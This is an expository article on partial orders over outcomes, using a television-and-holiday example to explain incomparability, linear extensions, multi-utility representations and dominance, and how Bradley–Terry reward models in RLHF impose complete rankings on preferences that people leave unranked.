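# Partial orders over outcomes in value learning: when options can be compared and why unlike goods resist ranking

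## Preferences as orderings

In economics, decision theory and philosophy, a preference is a person's judgment that one thing ranks above, below or level with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates such comparisons from verdicts on a single item ("this is good") and from impersonal claims that one thing is simply better than another. A person's comparisons together form an ordering. Ordinary experience suggests that this ordering has gaps, since people rank some pairs of options at once but cannot rank others however long they consider them. A partial order is the mathematical description of a ranking with such gaps, though much of the theory of choice assumes that there are none. The gaps now have some practical importance because developers train AI systems on human comparisons, and the usual training method assigns numbers that rank even the pairs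 people leave unranked.

### Three televisions and a holiday

Suppose that a buyer with $400 to spend is looking at four options. Quality is a reviewer's score for the picture, out of ten.

| Option | Price | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| A, a television | $400 | 8 |
| B, a television | $400 | 6 |
| C, a television | $300 | 6 |
| H, a holiday | $400 | none |

She prefers A to B because they cost the same and A has the better picture. She prefers C to B because they have the same picture and C costs $100 less. A's picture is two points better than C's, but A costs $100 more, and she has not decided whether the better picture is worth the extra money. The holiday, H, costs the same as A and B, but this does not help her much because a holiday has no picture to compare with theirs. She leaves H unranked against all three televisions.

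Price and picture quality are attributes, which people use to describe and compare options. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A and C both dominate B, but neither dominates the other. The buyer finds the comparisons with B easy because dominance requires no rate of exchange between attributes. The buyer has no such rate, but someone who did could also compare A and C. At $60 per point of quality, A's two-point lead over C is worth $120, enough to make A the better choice, while at $40 per point C is better.

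### Preorders, partial orders and completeness

The standard definitions use a single relation, "at least as good as". A ranking is a preorder if it is reflexive (each option is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). The buyer's ranking meets both conditions. Transitivity is more useful when there are more options. Suppose the shop adds a fourth television, D, at $450 with quality 5. If she ranks B above D, transitivity implies that she also ranks A and C above D, so she doesn't need to be asked about those pairs.

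A partial order is a preorder in which two different options never tie. If a shop sells option B in black and in white, and a buyer does not care about the colour, the two versions tie and her ranking is only a preorder. Treating them as one option makes it a partial order again. Grouping tied options in this way turns any preorder into a partial order. A post on value learning, *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, applies this grouping to rankings of whole worlds, though its author has since replaced the model. In the post's example, a world with more smiling people ranks higher, but only against worlds that match it in every other way.

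Completeness is the further condition that, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. The buyer's ranking is incomplete because she ranks only two of the six pairs that her four options make. This need not be a problem for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who has to choose one of five objects, and knows that she prefers the first to each of the others, doesn't need to rank the other four.

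### Four answers to a comparison

How outcomes x and y relate in a preference ordering depends on two yes-or-no questions: whether x is at least as good as y, and whether y is at least as good as x. The answers can combine in four ways.

| x at least as good as y? | y at least as good as x? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | x is better |
| no | yes | x is worse |
| yes | yes | indifferent |
| no | no | incomparable |

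Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse, since in both cases the person prefers neither option. We can tell them apart by slightly improving one option. If a shop takes $10 off the price of television A, the buyer prefers the discounted set, A+, to A. If she was indifferent between A and a holiday, H, then A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as H, so by transitivity A+ is at least as good as H. H cannot also be at least as good as A+, because A ties with H and would then be at least as good as A+, which contradicts her preference for A+ over A. An indifferent buyer must therefore prefer the discounted television to the holiday.

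The buyer in the example, by contrast, still cannot choose between a television and a week away after ten dollars comes off the television's price. Her answer was therefore "incomparable" all along. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at this test in 1954 and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa; philosophers later applied the argument to value itself as well as to people's preferences.

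The test depends on transitivity and on an improvement large enough to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard puzzle about a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and might call every such pair a tie, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth. A one-cent discount might likewise leave the buyer unmoved simply because it is too small to notice. Any improvement to one option should break a true tie, but incomparability can persist through a range of improvements. A large enough change can still settle the choice. If A cost $50, she might well take it over the holiday.

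The test also doesn't show why she cannot rank the two. The same encyclopedia entry sorts incomplete preferences by how a person could resolve them. Some can be resolved in only one way, once she learns more or thinks harder. Others could be resolved in several ways, and nothing yet settles which. Others cannot be resolved at all, and the entry's examples include a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a person who lacks information or faces an ambiguous question from one who sees a real conflict between objectives, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car. She could answer "I can't say" in any of these cases. The difference matters to anyone learning from that answer, because more information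 would help with the entry's first kind of incomplete preference but not its last.

Writers use "incomparable" in different senses. In the table, two options are incomparable when neither ranks at least as high as the other. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses the word more narrowly, for cases where no positive value relation holds between two things, and she believes that there are more such relations than better, worse and equal.

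### Value learning and reward models

Value learning is the project of building AI systems that infer what people value from their choices, judgements or behaviour. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe an assistant that should help a person get as much utility as possible, where utility is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is by her own standards. Only she knows her utility function, so the assistant has to learn it. The word "value" causes some confusion in this field because, as Lambert observes in *The Nature of Preferences*, it means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and numerical reward) but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of AI alignment.

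Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made learning from comparisons practical on a large scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted simulated robots and Atari-playing programs to learn tasks without a programmer defining success. People watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. A neural network learned to give clips scores that predicted these choices, and a second network, which controlled the behaviour, learned to earn high scores. Teaching a new behaviour such as a backflip took about an hour of human time. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because, in some domains, people found comparisons easier to give.

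The scoring network is a reward model, a function trained on human comparisons that scores outcomes for an AI system to pursue. Developers of language models use the same idea, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the stages. They start with a model that has learned to follow instructions, then train a reward model on people's comparisons of two answers to the same request. Further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well.

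### The Bradley–Terry formula

Between the comparisons and the scores stands a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write u(x) for the score of option x. Then, in the form that *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives,

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half where the difference is zero. Suppose that television A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73. The model predicts that a person who compares the two will pick A about 73 times in 100. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives an estimate of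 who will win.

Training works backwards from people's answers, adjusting the scores to make those answers as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Scores of 102 and 101 would yield the same 73 per cent, so a score has no meaning as an absolute amount of goodness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the most common objective for reward models. It is convenient because nobody has to say how good anything is.

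Suppose that training ends with scores of 2 for A, 1.5 for C and 1 for B. These scores respect both of the buyer's stated preferences, but they also place A above C, which she never did. A reward model computes a score from a description, so it will also produce one for the holiday, H, even if nobody has compared H with anything. If that score is 1.5, H ranks below A, above B and level with C. Changing the score would not solve the problem, because A and B have different scores and H cannot tie with both. The tie with C is also wrong, since any improvement that raised C's score would put C above H, while a small improvement would not resolve the buyer's difficulty in choosing between them. The scores rank all six pairs of options, although the buyer ranked only two. A representation with several utilities, one for each attribute, can avoid this.

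A probability near one half can mean that people could not rank the two options, that the options truly tied, or that two groups held firm and opposite preferences, so the probabilities alone do not show where the ordering has gaps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The way researchers collect the data hides the gaps further. In the 2017 experiments, people could give all four answers, but Christiano and colleagues recorded a preference as a full vote for one clip and a tie as half a vote for each, and left "unable to compare" out of the database. Because the clips were so short, many of those answers may have meant only that there was too little to see. Still, a learner trained on such a database cannot distinguish a pair that somebody could not rank from a pair that nobody saw. For many later datasets, annotators could not give that answer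 at all. Benavoli and colleagues describe the usual practice with language models as a forced choice, in which the annotator must pick one of two responses. An undecided annotator may pick differently on different days, and the learner will mistake her indecision for irrationality.

Defenders of the formula can reply that it was never a theory of value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the model does not assume human values are literally a single number, and that a reward model is a proxy. That seems right about the statistics, but it is less reassuring once a system starts to pursue the score, because the system will give up one kind of outcome for another based on comparisons that no person made.

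A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s offers a deeper justification. If a person's preferences are complete and transitive, and meet two further conditions on how she ranks gambles (continuity and independence), then a single utility function represents them. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls this the result the practice relies on, but adds that essentially none of the conditions hold for human feedback. That claim is sweeping, and the lecture slide gives no measurements to support it. But the television buyer's preferences are incomplete, which is enough to keep the theorem from applying.

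*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reaches a milder conclusion, that a utility function is at best an approximation of what a person prefers. It calls the missing comparisons "preferential gaps" and gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. It also concedes that scores are attractive because they are compact. A thousand options form 499,500 pairs, and a bare list of comparisons would be enormous and give almost no guidance about the next new option. Any replacement for the single score must also be compact.

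Because people's rankings have gaps, we need to know which comparisons people make when they are free to decline, and why a buyer can rank two televisions at the same price but not a television and a holiday at the same price. A learner that has seen her rank two pairs out of six also needs a principle for deciding what, if anything, to infer about the other four.

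## When preferences form a partial order

Formally, a relation such as "at least as good as" is a set of ordered pairs. The buyer's four options make sixteen ordered pairs, counting each option paired with itself, and her relation contains six of them. Four pair an option with itself, as reflexivity requires, and the other two, (A, B) and (C, B), are her stated preferences. We learn nothing about the buyer from the reflexive pairs, but representing her ranking by utilities depends on them.

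Transitivity adds a pair only when one comparison ends with the option that starts another. Both of the buyer's preferences end with B, and she doesn't prefer B to any other option, so transitivity adds no pairs. Her six pairs already form a preorder, and because no two different options tie, they also form a partial order. A complete ranking of her options would contain at least ten pairs: four that match each option with itself, and at least one for each of the six comparisons between different options.

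Transitivity also makes it safe to group tied options. If the black and white versions of B tie, anything at least as good as the black one is at least as good as the white one, so the two can share a place in the ranking. The coffee drinker's apparent ties cannot be grouped this way, because grouping each cup with the next would put the first and the thousandth in one class.

### Cycles

Suppose a person judges x at least as good as y, y at least as good as z, and z at least as good as x. By transitivity, the first two judgments imply that x is at least as good as z. The third is the reverse, so x and z tie, and the same reasoning shows that the other pairs tie too. A preorder can contain this cycle, and grouping the ties turns the three options into one. But if she judged x strictly better than y, no preorder could contain all three judgments, because the other two imply that y is at least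 as good as x. Anyone who wants an ordering then has to drop or reinterpret one of her judgments.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A woman prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the other two colours look equally attractive to her. This cycle starts with her judgments of single colours, where her ties are already intransitive. For example, she likes the red ball in box 1 better than the one in box 2, yet both seem to tie with the one in box 3.

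Such cases suggest that real people can have cyclic preferences. The best-known argument that they should not is the money pump, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. In the encyclopedia's version, a stamp collector prefers a first stamp to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. She will pay ten cents to exchange any stamp for one she likes better. After three exchanges she owns the stamp she started with and has lost thirty cents. The argument assumes that she can rank combinations of stamps and money, and that she is always willing to pay something more for a better stamp, however much she has already paid. The gaps in the television buyer's preferences create no cycle, so this argument does not apply to her. Whether gaps expose people to other losses is a separate dispute.

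### Dropping completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed completeness in their utility theorem but, as Drago and colleagues point out, they disputed it themselves. They conceded that a person might be unable to say either which of two alternatives she prefers or that they are equally desirable. They thought that how often this happens to individuals and organizations was a question of fact that deserved more study. They defended the assumption mainly by pointing out that economists' usual method at the time also required it. That method relied on indifference curves, which join combinations of goods that a person finds equally desirable. They expected that without completeness, utility would become a vector, a list of several numbers instead of one. They thought such a theory was possible but more complicated and less satisfactory, and they did not develop it.

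In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought the other axioms also described people inaccurately, but completeness was the one he found hard to accept even as an ideal. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them and may feel unable to say honestly what she would choose. Others are too complex for intuition, and some she can answer only roughly. For example, she might prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, and prefer the gamble if the odds are reversed, but be unwilling to name the exact odds at which her preference changes. Aumann doubted that rationality requires her to name them.

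Several familiar inferences fail when a ranking is incomplete. In a complete ranking, if C is not at least as good as A, then A is better than C, but this does not follow for the buyer. Her lack of preference is also not transitive. She has no preference between A and H, or between H and B, but she prefers A to B. In a complete ranking, A and H would tie, as would H and B, so A and B would tie too. She also has no best option, meaning one at least as good as all the others, although she ranks nothing above A, C or H.

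A utility function can still represent partially ordered preferences, but in a weaker sense. Aumann's utility function gives x a higher number than y whenever a person prefers x to y, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. The reward model's scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 for televisions A, C and B meet this condition, and so would scores of 1.5, 2 and 1.

Aumann (1964) corrected *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, withdrawing one theorem that was false as originally stated. He showed that the theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if the Archimedean assumption is strengthened. This is, roughly, the assumption that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

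### Filling in the gaps

A linear extension of a partial order is a complete ranking that keeps all its comparisons and fills in the missing ones. The buyer's ordering has eight linear extensions. B must come below both A and C, which leaves two orders for the televisions, and the holiday can go in any of four places in each.

| Position of H | A above C | C above A |
|---|---|---|
| First | H, A, C, B | H, C, A, B |
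| Second | A, H, C, B | C, H, A, B |
| Third | A, C, H, B | C, A, H, B |
| Last | A, C, B, H | C, A, B, H |

Four options can be put in 24 different orders, and her two preferences rule out sixteen. The remaining eight should not be treated as equally likely guesses about what she really thinks, because she has said nothing about the holiday and the guesses would imply a preference about it. A comes above H in five of the eight and B comes above H in only two, so she would seem to prefer the holiday to television B. This difference arises only because B has two televisions above it and A has none.

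Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order has at least one linear extension, and *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) takes this result as a starting point for its account of incomplete preferences. For a finite set of options, an extension is easy to build by listing an option that no other option beats, removing it, and repeating with the rest. For infinite sets, the proof relies on a principle such as the axiom of choice, which guarantees that an extension exists without constructing one.

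The proof extends the partial order one incomparable pair at a time. If two options A and H are incomparable, we can add the comparison "A above H" without contradiction, because a contradiction would require H to already rank at least as high as A. We then add whatever follows by transitivity and move on to the next pair that is still incomparable. Adding "H above A" instead would have been just as consistent. Since any incomparable pair can be ranked either way, the only comparisons that all the linear extensions share are those in the original partial order.

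*Coordinate-free utility theory* also concludes from Szpilrajn's theorem that any incomplete preference has at least one utility function that represents it. For finitely many options this is true in Aumann's weaker sense, because one can number the options in the order given by a linear extension. It can fail for infinitely many options. Suppose a buyer cares first about safety and uses price only to break ties, and both vary continuously. Her ranking is complete, but no utility function with real-number values can reproduce it, because each level of safety would need its own separate interval on the number line and there are too many levels to fit.

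### Representation by several utilities

The complete rankings that extend a buyer's partial order all agree only where she has a preference. A set of them can therefore represent her preferences exactly, whereas any single one also ranks options she cannot compare. In a multi-utility representation, x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in some set U. If two functions in U rank a pair in opposite orders, the pair is incomparable.

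Two of the eight extensions are enough to represent the buyer's preferences. One ranks the options A, C, B, H from best to worst, and the other ranks them H, C, A, B. Numbering the places in each ranking from 4 down to 1 gives two utility functions.

| | A | C | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| u₂ | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Both functions rank A and C above B. They order A and C differently, and they also differ on how the holiday compares with each television. Together they reproduce her two preferences and leave the other four pairs unranked, as she does. A single function could not do this, because it would rank all six pairs.

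Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced the general measure, called the dimension of a partial order, in 1941. It is the smallest number of linear extensions that together recover the order. The buyer's ordering has dimension two, though she may care about more than two things. Price and picture quality are enough to order the televisions, but they cannot account for the holiday. H costs the same as A, so any picture score we gave it would produce a preference or a tie between them, and she has neither. A natural description of her reasons might add a third attribute, such as rest. The two functions in the table don't represent attributes like these and are just the smallest set that records her answers.

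Some partial orders need three linear extensions to represent them. Imagine televisions that cost the same and may come with any combination of a recorder, better speakers and a wall mount. A buyer ranks one television above another only if it has all the other's extras and at least one more. She does not rank "recorder only" against "speakers and mount", so some extension must put "recorder only" higher. She also does not rank "speakers only" against "recorder and mount", so some extension must put "speakers only" higher. One extension cannot do both, because it would have to rank "recorder only" above "speakers and mount", "speakers and mount" above "speakers only", "speakers only" above "recorder and mount", and "recorder and mount" above "recorder only", which is a cycle. Putting "mount only" above "recorder and speakers" conflicts with each of these comparisons in the same way, so all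 three need separate extensions.

The dimension of a large ordering is hard to find. Deciding whether it is at most three is NP-complete, a result that Drago and colleagues attribute to Mihalis Yannakakis. Given three proposed extensions, a computer can quickly check that they recover the ordering, but no known method of finding them stays fast as the number of options grows. The smallest number of utilities that can represent a finite partial order equals its dimension, so finding the most compact representation is just as hard. When learning utilities from data, Drago and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that an engineer already knows the number of objectives.

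A representation always exists if the number of functions does not matter. Each option z gets a function that assigns 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, transitivity ensures that x scores 1 wherever y does. Conversely, suppose that x scores at least as high as y on every function. On the function for y, y scores 1 by reflexivity, so x also scores 1, which means that x is at least as good as y. The argument requires only reflexivity and transitivity, but it produces one function per option, so the buyer gets four functions where two would be enough.

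These functions also jump from 0 to 1, which is awkward when options vary smoothly, because a small change in price should usually make only a small change in utility. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, found representations that give each option a vector of utilities that vary continuously or nearly so, for preferences that are, in his phrase, "not too incomplete". This restriction does not matter for a short list of televisions, but on an infinite range of options, reflexivity and transitivity alone do not guarantee such utilities.

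### Gambles

The places in a ranking carry no information about distance. Replacing u₁'s scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 with 400, 3, 2 and 1 would leave the buyer's ordering unchanged. Preferences over gambles do contain such information, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok extended the multi-utility representation to them in 2004. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, sets out their result and its limits. Write p and q for two gambles, or lotteries, and E_p[u] for the average of u over the outcomes of p, weighted by their probabilities. The representation is

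p at least as good as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

It exists if and only if the person's ranking of gambles is a preorder that satisfies independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing both gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their comparison unchanged. The buyer prefers A to B, so she must also prefer an even chance of A or the holiday to an even chance of B or the holiday, even though she cannot rank the holiday against either television. Continuity requires that if p stays at least as good as q through a series of ever smaller adjustments to both, then p is still at least as good as q at the limit. These are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, without completeness.

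Two people can rank the sure options identically and still choose differently when offered a gamble. Suppose the buyer must choose between television C and a coin toss between A and H. With the utilities in the table, the coin toss averages 2.5 on u₁ and 3 on u₂, while C scores 3 on both, so she prefers C. If C's score on u₁ were 2.1 instead of 3, her comparisons among the four sure options would stay the same, but she would prefer the coin toss because it would score higher than C on u₁ and the same on u₂. We therefore can't determine which of these utilities to use from her comparisons of sure options alone.

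Uniqueness is correspondingly stronger. If two sets of functions represent the same preferences over gambles, they generate the same collection of functions once we allow rescaling by positive numbers, adding constants, mixing and taking limits. But the theorem does not limit how many functions a set may need to contain.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved their theorem for outcomes that form a compact metric space, a technical condition that any finite list satisfies, and allowed gambles with infinitely many possible results. They left open whether it also holds for simple gambles, those with finitely many possible results, on an arbitrary set of outcomes. Leonetti shows that it does if the set is finite or its outcomes can be listed one after another, like the whole numbers. If there are too many outcomes to list, some preferences satisfy all the theorem's conditions but have no such representation.

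### Three sources of the same ordering

A diagram of the televisions would place A and C side by side above B, with a line from each down to B. A buyer could have at least three reasons for leaving A and C unconnected, and the diagram doesn't show which applies.

A television buyer may have no rate at which she will trade price for picture quality. She can then rank one television above another only by dominance, meaning that it is at least as good on both attributes and better on at least one. If two televisions have the same price, she can rank them by picture quality. Leonetti gives the similar example of a car buyer who weighs price, fuel efficiency, safety and style.

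Alternatively, she may have a rate but know it only roughly. Suppose she is sure that a point of picture quality is worth between $40 and $60 to her. A's two-point lead over C is then worth between $80 and $120, and C is $100 cheaper, so A is better at some of the rates she accepts and C is better at others. Both are better than B at every rate in her range. Leonetti similarly describes the functions in a multi-utility representation as tastes or attitudes to risk that a person thinks she may turn out to have. The functions can also belong to different people. If one member of a household ranks the four options A, C, B, H and another ranks them H, C, A, B, the comparisons on which they agree are exactly the buyer's partial order, even though each of them can rank all four options.

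The third possibility is that she has a complete ranking and nobody has asked her about the rest of it. A researcher who asked her to compare only A with B and C with B would draw the same diagram.

Missing facts about the options have a similar effect. Huelsman (2024), in *Preference Reasoning Under Partial Alternatives*, considers a shopper who knows what she wants but is reading online listings that omit some details. He says that one item possibly dominates another if some way of filling in the missing details would make it preferred, and necessarily dominates it if every way would. A $300 television listed without a picture score possibly dominates B, which costs $400 and scores 6. If the seller adds that the score is at least 7, the $300 television necessarily dominates B, and the shopper can rank the two without knowing the exact score. Checking for dominance is easy when she compares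 attributes in strict order of importance, but Huelsman proves that checking for possible dominance is NP-complete when an ordered list of logical conditions determines each option's rank.

Changing a price can distinguish cases that have the same diagram. If the buyer ranks by dominance alone, no discount on C will make her prefer it to A while A has the better picture. If her rate lies between $40 and $60 per point of quality, cutting C's price to $275 makes it $125 cheaper than A, which is more than A's lead in quality can be worth to her, so she will prefer C. Raising C's price to $325 makes it only $75 cheaper, so she will prefer A. If she has a complete ranking, she can say which she prefers at the original prices when asked.

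Ranking by dominance alone amounts to accepting every positive rate of exchange, however extreme. A real buyer probably doesn't do this, since she would presumably take C over A if C cost $20. A rough rate seems to explain the case of the two televisions better, but it is less clear that she has one for the television and the holiday.

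## What a shared category, a fixed price or a fixed quality adds

Three conditions allow the buyer to rank television A above television B without a rate of exchange between attributes. First, the same attributes apply to both televisions. Second, she knows which direction is better on each attribute, and other people must agree with her about this if they are to share her ranking. Third, neither television is better on one attribute and worse on another. If all three conditions hold and the televisions differ at all, one dominates the other.

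Each pair that she leaves unranked fails at least one condition. Of A and C, one is cheaper and the other has the better picture. The only listed attribute that the holiday shares with the televisions is price. Two televisions can also fail a condition because people disagree about whether more of an attribute is better. A family with a large living room may want the biggest screen, while someone furnishing a small kitchen may want the smallest.

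The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same problem for larger decisions, such as choosing a design for a building. The designs can be ranked by cost, sustainability, appearance and fire safety. If no two rankings put a pair of designs in opposite orders, one design is better than another when at least one ranking places it higher. When the rankings conflict, no equally simple rule is plausible in every case. For example, treating every conflict as a tie can let a small disadvantage cancel a large advantage.

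### Good of a kind

If two options belong to the same category, we normally know which attributes apply to both and which direction is better on each. Two televisions both have pictures, for example, and people buy televisions to watch them, so a sharper picture is better.

The philosopher Peter Geach gave a reason for this in the 1950s, based on grammar. We can check separately that a red car is red and that it is a car. We cannot do the same with "a small elephant", because the animal is small only for an elephant. Geach argued that "good" works like "small". A good knife is good as a knife, and we have to know what knives are for before we can tell which of its features count. Judith Jarvis Thomson similarly argued that things are good in some particular way, such as good to use or good for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites her among those who think a comparison makes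 no sense until we specify the respect in which we are comparing things, or the "covering consideration".

On this view, the question of whether the television is better than the holiday is incomplete until someone specifies a purpose. If the purpose is resting after a hard year, the buyer might choose at once. Some comparisons across kinds seem clear without a stated purpose, so a shared kind cannot be strictly necessary. Geach's point is most helpful for things with a standard use. Knowing that something is a television is enough to work out most of what would make it a good one, which is much less true of a painting.

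### How often dominance settles a comparison

Options in the same category can still conflict, as televisions A and C do, but holding an attribute equal can prevent this. If C also cost $400, it would differ from A only in picture quality, and the buyer would prefer A. We can calculate how much this helps when options have more attributes.

Suppose that two options have n attributes, that exact ties never occur, and that the attributes are independent, so doing better on one says nothing about the others. The first option is better on any given attribute with probability one half, and better on all n with probability (1/2)ⁿ. The second has the same chance of being better on all of them, and both cannot happen at once, so we add the two:

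P(one option dominates the other) = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1 − n)

Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues derive the same formula for engineering problems with several goals in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021). The formula holds whether prices cluster around $400 or spread out evenly, because independent continuous attributes can all be rescaled to a uniform distribution without changing the order of their values, as Ilienko and Jin note in *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026).

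If the options are equal on one attribute, only n − 1 attributes can conflict, and the probability doubles.

| Number of attributes | Chance of dominance | Chance with one attribute held equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 1/256 |

When only price and picture quality matter, fixing either one makes every pair comparable. But if the buyer cared about ten independent attributes, including price, fixing the price would still leave 255 out of 256 pairs unranked. Two televisions at the same price are easy to compare only if she cares about little besides the picture, or if the other differences also favor the one with the better picture.

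Dominance also becomes rare in long lists as the number of attributes increases. With two independent attributes, it would rank about half of the 499,500 pairs in a list of a thousand options. With twenty, the expected number of ranked pairs is slightly less than one. Ilienko and Jin prove that there is a threshold number of attributes, about twice the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, which is close to twenty for a thousand options. If the number of attributes rises further and further above this threshold as lists grow, the chance that any option is dominated falls towards zero.

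Allmendinger and colleagues also counted undominated options in artificial problems, each with 1,024 possible solutions. With two goals, fewer than 5 per cent of the solutions were undominated, so someone choosing among them could use dominance to discard nearly all of them. The undominated share was about half with seven goals and more than 99 per cent with twenty, when dominance would rule out almost nothing.

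Real attributes are rarely independent. When they are positively correlated, an option that is better on one attribute tends to be better on the others, so dominance is more likely. Negative correlation makes it less likely. For two attributes whose values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the chance that one option dominates the other is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. A correlation of 0.5 raises this chance from one half to two thirds, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to one third.

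Televisions with better pictures usually cost more, so picture quality and cheapness are negatively correlated. Shops also have little reason to stock a television that is both worse and more expensive than the one beside it. A buyer will therefore probably meet fewer cases of dominance than the formula predicts. Holding the price equal removes the conflict between price and quality, but there may still be a conflict between picture and sound. Among televisions that all cost $400, a maker that spent more on the picture had less to spend on the speakers.

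### Other things equal

Logicians call a comparison that holds everything else fixed a *ceteris paribus* ("other things equal") preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the formal study of preference to books by Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963.

Von Wright explained preferences by the changes a person would welcome. Suppose someone prefers a television to a holiday. If she has both, she would rather lose the holiday than the television. If she has only the television, she would rather keep it than exchange it for the holiday, and if she has only the holiday, she would rather exchange it for the television. If she has neither, she would rather gain the television than the holiday. In each case, she is comparing having only the television with having only the holiday.

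He also required everything else to stay constant, a principle he called amplification. If p and q are the two things compared and r is any other fact, then p is preferred to q exactly when

(p and r) is preferred to (q and r), and (p and not r) is preferred to (q and not r).

van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, illustrate this with someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella. She might still prefer an umbrella and boots to a raincoat without boots. This does not contradict her preference, because the boots have changed as well. To state the idea precisely, they sort possible situations into classes whose members agree on everything else, and they ignore comparisons between classes.

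For the televisions, "a sharper picture is better, other things equal" lets us compare A with B, since both cost $400. "A lower price is better, other things equal" lets us compare C with B, since both have a picture score of 6. Neither statement lets us compare A with C. Transitivity can extend the comparisons to some pairs that differ in both respects. If a television E costs $300 and has a picture score of 8, the buyer prefers E to A because it is cheaper and A to B because its picture is sharper, so she prefers E to B. Every case of dominance breaks down into steps like these, each improving one attribute without changing the others, provided that we can include options that no shop sells. No such series of steps connects A and C, because going from either to the other makes one attribute worse.

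*Ceteris paribus* preferences therefore produce a partial order even when no one is undecided. They may also be very common. *CP-nets* (2011), which develops a compact way for computers to store such preferences, quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's remark that most of the preferences we express or act on seem to be of this type. If he is right, someone who hears "I prefer a sharper picture" learns that the speaker considers sharper better, but not how much the speaker would pay for the added sharpness.

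Van Benthem and colleagues distinguish "other things equal" from "other things normal". Suppose a man says he prefers larger screens. If he means "other things equal", he must prefer the larger screen however we fix the other facts, even in a kitchen where it would block the window. If he means "other things normal", the kitchen is an exception and his general preference still holds. People rarely say which they mean, so a listener who assumes "other things equal" may credit them with preferences they don't have.

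"Equal" also has to mean more than "hard to tell apart". The balls that seemed equal to the woman with the Christmas ornaments did not form consistent classes. Two televisions at $400, however, have exactly the same price, so any third that matches one in price also matches the other.

### What all buyers agree on

So far, one person has been comparing the options. Economists draw a related distinction for all the customers in a market, and *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products* (Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1986) credits the distinction to Kelvin Lancaster. Two products differ vertically when one has more of every attribute and all customers rank them the same way. They differ horizontally when one has more of some attributes and less of others, so customers with different tastes prefer different products.

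Gabszewicz and Thisse illustrate both with a road through a valley. People live along it from point 0 to point 1, and two shops sell identical goods. If the shops stand at 0.3 and 0.7, each resident prefers the nearer one, which depends on where they live. If zoning rules keep shops out of the residential stretch and they stand at 1.2 and 1.5, everyone lives nearer to the shop at 1.2 and prefers it. Residents care about distance in the same way in both cases, but they all rank the shops alike only in the second.

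This agreement assumes equal prices, at which everyone who cares only about picture quality prefers A to C. At the actual prices, buyers who trade money for quality at different rates can disagree. Gabszewicz and Thisse explain that low-quality products survive because sellers offer them at a discount to people with lower incomes or a weaker desire for quality.

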